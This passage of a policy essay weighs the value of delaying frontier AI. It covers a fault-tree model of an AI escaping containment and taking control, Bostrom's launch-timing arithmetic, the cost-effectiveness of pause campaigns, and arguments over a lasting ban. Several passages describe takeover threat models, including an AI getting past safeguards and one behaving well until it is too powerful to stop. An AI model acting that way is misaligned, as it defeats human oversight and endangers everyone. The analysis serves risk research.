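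Chinese reactions were hostile. According to Alberto, the state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The newspaper had grounds for saying so, because the plan combined a slowdown with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, to keep China from overtaking the United States during the slowdown.

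Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and rarely more than a few months apart from each other. A six-week delay is therefore unlikely to let a Chinese company overtake Anthropic, but it could easily let Google do so. Competition between American companies is the most immediate obstacle to a longer voluntary pause, even though their executives talk more about China.

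OpenAI and Anthropic have copied each other to some extent. Amodei thinks companies imitate good practices when they help a rival recruit. He says he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. Soon after Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, Altman made the same promise. Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common standard, though no other developer had agreed to use it when Pachocki proposed it.

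In their November essay, Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing companies, this uncertainty also makes restraint harder to sustain. The evaluators were supposed to solve this problem, but thezvi reports that neither company has given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

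## Estimates of what a delay or a campaign is worth

A six-week delay like Anthropic's is worth something only if it makes a catastrophe less likely. Nobody can observe that probability, so an analyst has to break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and work out which steps a delay would change.

### Where an intervention enters

Engineers use a method called a fault tree to do this for nuclear power plants. They put the disaster at the top and work down through the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that everything below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of the events is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself and takes control from people. Six conditions must all hold:

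- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- Somebody builds an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails, and the AI gains enough power to dominate the world.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from doing harm.

The actions of researchers and their employers matter most for whether anyone builds the AI and whether its goals are made safe. The goals can end up unsafe because nobody tries to make them safe, because the theory is wrong, because programmers implement it badly, or because someone such as a rogue employee interferes. Persuasion could make it more likely that someone tries, and a delay could leave more time to correct the theory. Barrett and Baum also identify where outsiders' decisions could matter, such as when a board that reviews risky research stops a project or insists on containment.

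Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought the values too uncertain, but invented ones show how the tree works. Suppose the six conditions have probabilities of 90%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 90% and 90%, each assuming that the ones before it hold. Multiplying them gives a 14% chance of catastrophe. If a delay cuts the chance that attempts at safe goals fail from 40% to 36%, the total falls to 12.6%. But the delay may also let unused chips pile up, which Barrett and Baum list as one way an AI could improve too fast for anyone to contain. If that raises the chance of failed containment from 60% to 67%, the total returns to about 14%.

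They were also unsure about some of the gates. They list four types of safety measure that developers could build into an AI in advance, but nobody knows whether one would be enough or all four are necessary. With each measure working half the time, independently of the others, the chance of failure is 6% if one is enough and 94% if all four are necessary. Ten years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still finds analyses of catastrophic AI risk difficult to use for comparing policies.

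### What a month buys

The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a delay of *d* months postpones growth in task length by a factor of 2^(*d*/3.6), which is about 1.2 for one month, 1.3 for six weeks and 10 for a year. The best public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. If the trend continued, halting the whole frontier for six weeks would postpone an increase from 27 to 35 hours. If one company stopped and a rival two weeks behind carried on, the frontier would be delayed by only two weeks, and the factor would fall to 1.1.

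An estimate of how much less capable AI would be on a given date doesn't measure how much safer it would be, because that depends on how people use the extra time. Suppose the risk is 10%, which was the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey, and that safety research removes 1% of the remaining risk each month. A month's delay would then lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or by 0.5 points if the risk were 50%.

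Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that an extra month improves safety more late in development than early. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, but once a company has built it, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects safety progress to be very rapid for the first weeks or months after that, fast for about another year, and much slower from then on. He advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully.

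*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a strong reason to stop before a dangerous model is trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and no one can reliably prove to a rival government that every copy of a model is gone. A government that waits until a dangerous model exists would have to control far more computers than one that prevents its training. Bostrom's plan therefore makes sense only if developers can keep a finished AGI contained and secure while they study it.

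A delay also leaves time to gather evidence about whether a system is safe. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes a safety test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. A single pass is weak evidence of which system the developers have, but repeated failures would reveal a very dangerous one. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

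Institutions need much longer than a month, as the SAFE AI Act's 18-month lead time shows. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. A month gained before a point of no return could be worth much more than a month gained after it, but he says nobody knows where those points are.

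Barnett therefore wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places and develop ways to monitor how the chips are used. A campaign for these measures could be valuable even if it didn't delay AI now, because it would make a later halt possible. Barnett works at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, so he has an interest in showing that time is short. But his proposals would be useful to any government that might one day want to slow AI.

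### What a month costs

A pause in training loses some of its value if research continues. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After a six-month pause, developers could therefore need about 1.7 to 8 times less computing power. This is another form of the overhang problem, caused by an accumulation of ideas rather than chips. If progress then ran 20% faster than usual, it would make up a one-month delay in five months. The pause would still have helped if dangerous systems arrived within those five months, but people would have less time to adapt to each new system.

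Work may also move to less careful developers. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could push research into the military, where the public would see less of it. A pause that starts too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he notes that any lead today is only a few months.

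In Bostrom's analysis, the largest harm from delay is that people would miss the benefits of superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that went well could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 with such medicine. Launching superintelligence immediately would then give them more expected years than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

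Few campaigners face a choice between now and never, so his timing model is more relevant. While people wait, some of them die, but safety research lowers the risk of the launch. The best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

*(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)*

where *m₀* is the yearly death rate before AGI, *m₁* the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. The table applies Bostrom's formula with his death rates, 2.5% before and 0.07% after.

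| Risk if launched today | Best delay if safety work removes 10% of the risk a year | If it removes 50% a year | If it removes 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Even in this model, which gives great weight to the benefits of AI, a 20% risk justifies a delay in all three columns. The delays would be longer with a realistic death rate. Bostrom gets a yearly rate of 2.5% by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, which assumes that a child and a pensioner are equally likely to die next year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day equals about 0.76% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the best delay for a 20% risk and 10% yearly safety progress rises from eight months to about 11 years, or slightly less if today's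 population is assumed to age.

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. By the same formula, with the same 10% yearly progress, someone with a 20% chance of dying each year should accept a launch at 65% risk. A healthy 20-year-old already has a death rate close to the one Bostrom expects after a successful launch, and so loses almost nothing by waiting. Bostrom concludes that the old, the ill and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off in policy is another reason for launching sooner.

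The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objects that people want not only long and healthy lives but also for their children to be happy and the world not to end. One reply is that many people also want their parents to live, which is a reason to hurry.

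The most important omission from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future generations. Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today and, according to a note to the forum version, set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk. If extinction also matters because it would prevent all later lives, deaths from ordinary causes during a few years of delay matter much less by comparison. Very long delays could then be worthwhile, as Bostrom showed in his 2003 work.

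Delaying AI carries some risk, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that danger against the risk from AI and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational. For example, if other threats have a 0.3% chance of ending humanity each year, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, waiting reduces the total risk only while the AI risk is above about 3%. Binder also warns that developers who care mainly about their own lives would accept larger risks than humanity should.

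### A campaign that costs $1 million

Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of delaying the frontier by a month. Suppose also that a month's delay lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. All of these figures are assumptions. The expected reduction in risk is

*0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005*

or 5 in 100,000. With about 8.2 billion people in the world, that amounts to 410,000 expected lives, at less than $2.50 each. The best health charities spend thousands of dollars to save a life.

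A cost this low should make donors suspicious as well as hopeful. Almost any campaign looks cheap when an analyst multiplies a small probability by the world's population, and this one would still look good if its chance of success were a hundred times lower. But the calculation leaves out the ways a campaign could make things worse. The table adds some of them, again with assumed figures.

| What changes from the first case | Expected change in risk, per 100,000 |
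|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 |
| The chance of success is 0.5% | −0.5 |
| A rival is a week behind and carries on, so the frontier loses only a week | about −1 |
| Faster progress after the pause cancels half of its benefit | −2.5 |
| The month comes at a critical stage and lowers the risk by 0.4 points | −20 |
| A 1% chance that the campaign inspires a new developer, raising the risk by 0.2 points | −3 |
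| A 3% chance of the same thing | +1 |
| The lead passes to a careless developer, so a month's delay raises the risk by 0.05 points | +2.5 |

A low chance of success makes the campaign less valuable but cannot make it harmful. The campaign is harmful on balance if it has serious enough side effects or if the delay itself is dangerous enough. If the delay is dangerous, a more effective campaign does more damage, so a donor should work out whether a month's delay would help before asking how likely the campaign is to achieve it.

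The deaths that AI might prevent can also reverse the result. If a successful AI ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, a month's delay would lead to about 5.2 million extra deaths, at 170,000 a day. That is 0.063% of the world's population, so for people alive today, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the extinction risk by more than about 0.063 percentage points. The assumed 0.1 points is above this threshold, though not by much. Waiting would probably lead to fewer than 5.2 million extra deaths, because new treatments take time to reach people and the AI might fail.

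Raising the price to $10 million would not change the sign either, but it might make the campaign less cost-effective than something else. If $1 million of safety research lowered the risk by 10 in 100,000, it would be more cost-effective than the campaign in the first row, though both would lower the risk.

A 5% chance of a month's delay is an expected delay of about 36 hours, twice the delay in the earlier example of 1% of researchers resigning. So 5% looks too optimistic for a campaign that works only by persuading individual engineers to quit, but it is more plausible for one that influences a law or a chief executive.

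Published estimates don't help much in estimating the campaign's chance of success, and they differ on the value of a month's delay. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by the leading country lowers the risk by more than four percentage points per month of pause, over 40 times the figure assumed here, but this depends on the high starting risk and the other assumptions discussed earlier. Dario Amodei also expects extra time to help a lot, but he gave no figure, and his company would benefit if its rivals had to slow down too.

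None of these people estimated what a campaign achieves per dollar. An advocacy group that makes such an estimate for its own work has a financial interest in the result, because it is also asking for donations. Donors can ask the group to state each input separately, include the chance that the campaign backfires, and get alternative values from someone who opposes a pause. Nobody could check the estimate against later events, because a single outcome can't reveal a change in probability as small as 5 in 100,000.

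### Could a ban last long enough?

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat four ways humanity could survive AI as layers of protection: technical barriers, a lasting ban, alignment and oversight. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It rises to about 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of working, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

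People who agree about the obstacles to a ban can disagree about how hard to push for one, because a ban reduces risk more when the other layers are less likely to work. By the same arithmetic, if every layer has a 50% chance of working, raising the ban's chance by one percentage point lowers the risk of destruction by 0.125 points. If every layer has a 10% chance, it lowers the risk by 0.73 points, almost six times as much. In the first case, the $1 million campaign's risk reduction of 5 in 100,000 is equivalent to raising the chance of a successful ban by 0.04 points.

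Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban. People don't agree that AI threatens their existence, governments and companies are tempted by its benefits, and each competitor gains from continuing while everyone shares the danger. The ban would also have to last for thousands of years. They suggest that people might accept one after long public reflection, as they came to reject slavery, or because AI systems persuaded them, but they pay most attention to the possibility that accidents would lead people to accept it.

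A small accident is fairly likely but may change nothing. A ban would probably follow a huge accident, but that is less likely and might leave few survivors to enforce the ban. To lead to a ban, an accident must also be clearly caused by AI and hard to prevent with a small fix. The summer's hacking incidents were plainly the work of AI, but they seem to have failed the last condition, because OpenAI could fix the gaps and restart training within weeks. Cars and air pollution kill millions of people a year and have not been banned, and Cappelen and colleagues admit that none of their examples of learning from accidents has restrained a technology for anywhere near a thousand years.

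This leads them to the uncomfortable argument that safety work may make a ban less likely by preventing accidents. Suppose a safeguard stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Nobody bans more powerful systems, and in 2040 one of them gets past the safeguard and destroys humanity. By saving the city, the safeguard may have removed the best chance of a ban. They propose preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban, and holding the whole industry responsible instead of one company. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

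Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that campaigners can count on a useful warning, because a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. They would rather rely on anger over lost jobs. Unions already know how to organise, and mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a technical fault. But rapid job losses would cause more anger than gradual ones, so their strategy might require campaigners to allow automation or even hasten it. They call this ethically dubious and warn that unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power.

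Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good case in which anger over automation led to a permanent ban. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, and their nearest exception is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. Unrest in Europe would also do little to change Chinese or American policy. The automation that creates support for a ban also makes the ban more expensive, because AI becomes harder to give up as more businesses use it.

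Other critics think the argument for a ban overstates the danger. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues fail to show that powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Countries, for instance, often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter each other because they have comparable power, and that people may be unable to deter a superintelligence. Leonard Dung points out that humanity may have other ways to survive, such as well-behaved AIs restraining dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method therefore gives an upper limit on the risk, but doubt that this limit is far above the actual risk.

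A ban could help without lasting for thousands of years. Sterri and Skjelbred also count a temporary moratorium as a ban, because it gives alignment researchers more time. As with relinquishment, delay is easier to defend than permanent abandonment. But they warn that if investors kept funding research while a ban kept its products off the market, lifting the ban could release very capable systems all at once. A temporary ban would need to stop work on more powerful models, let alignment research continue, and end gradually.
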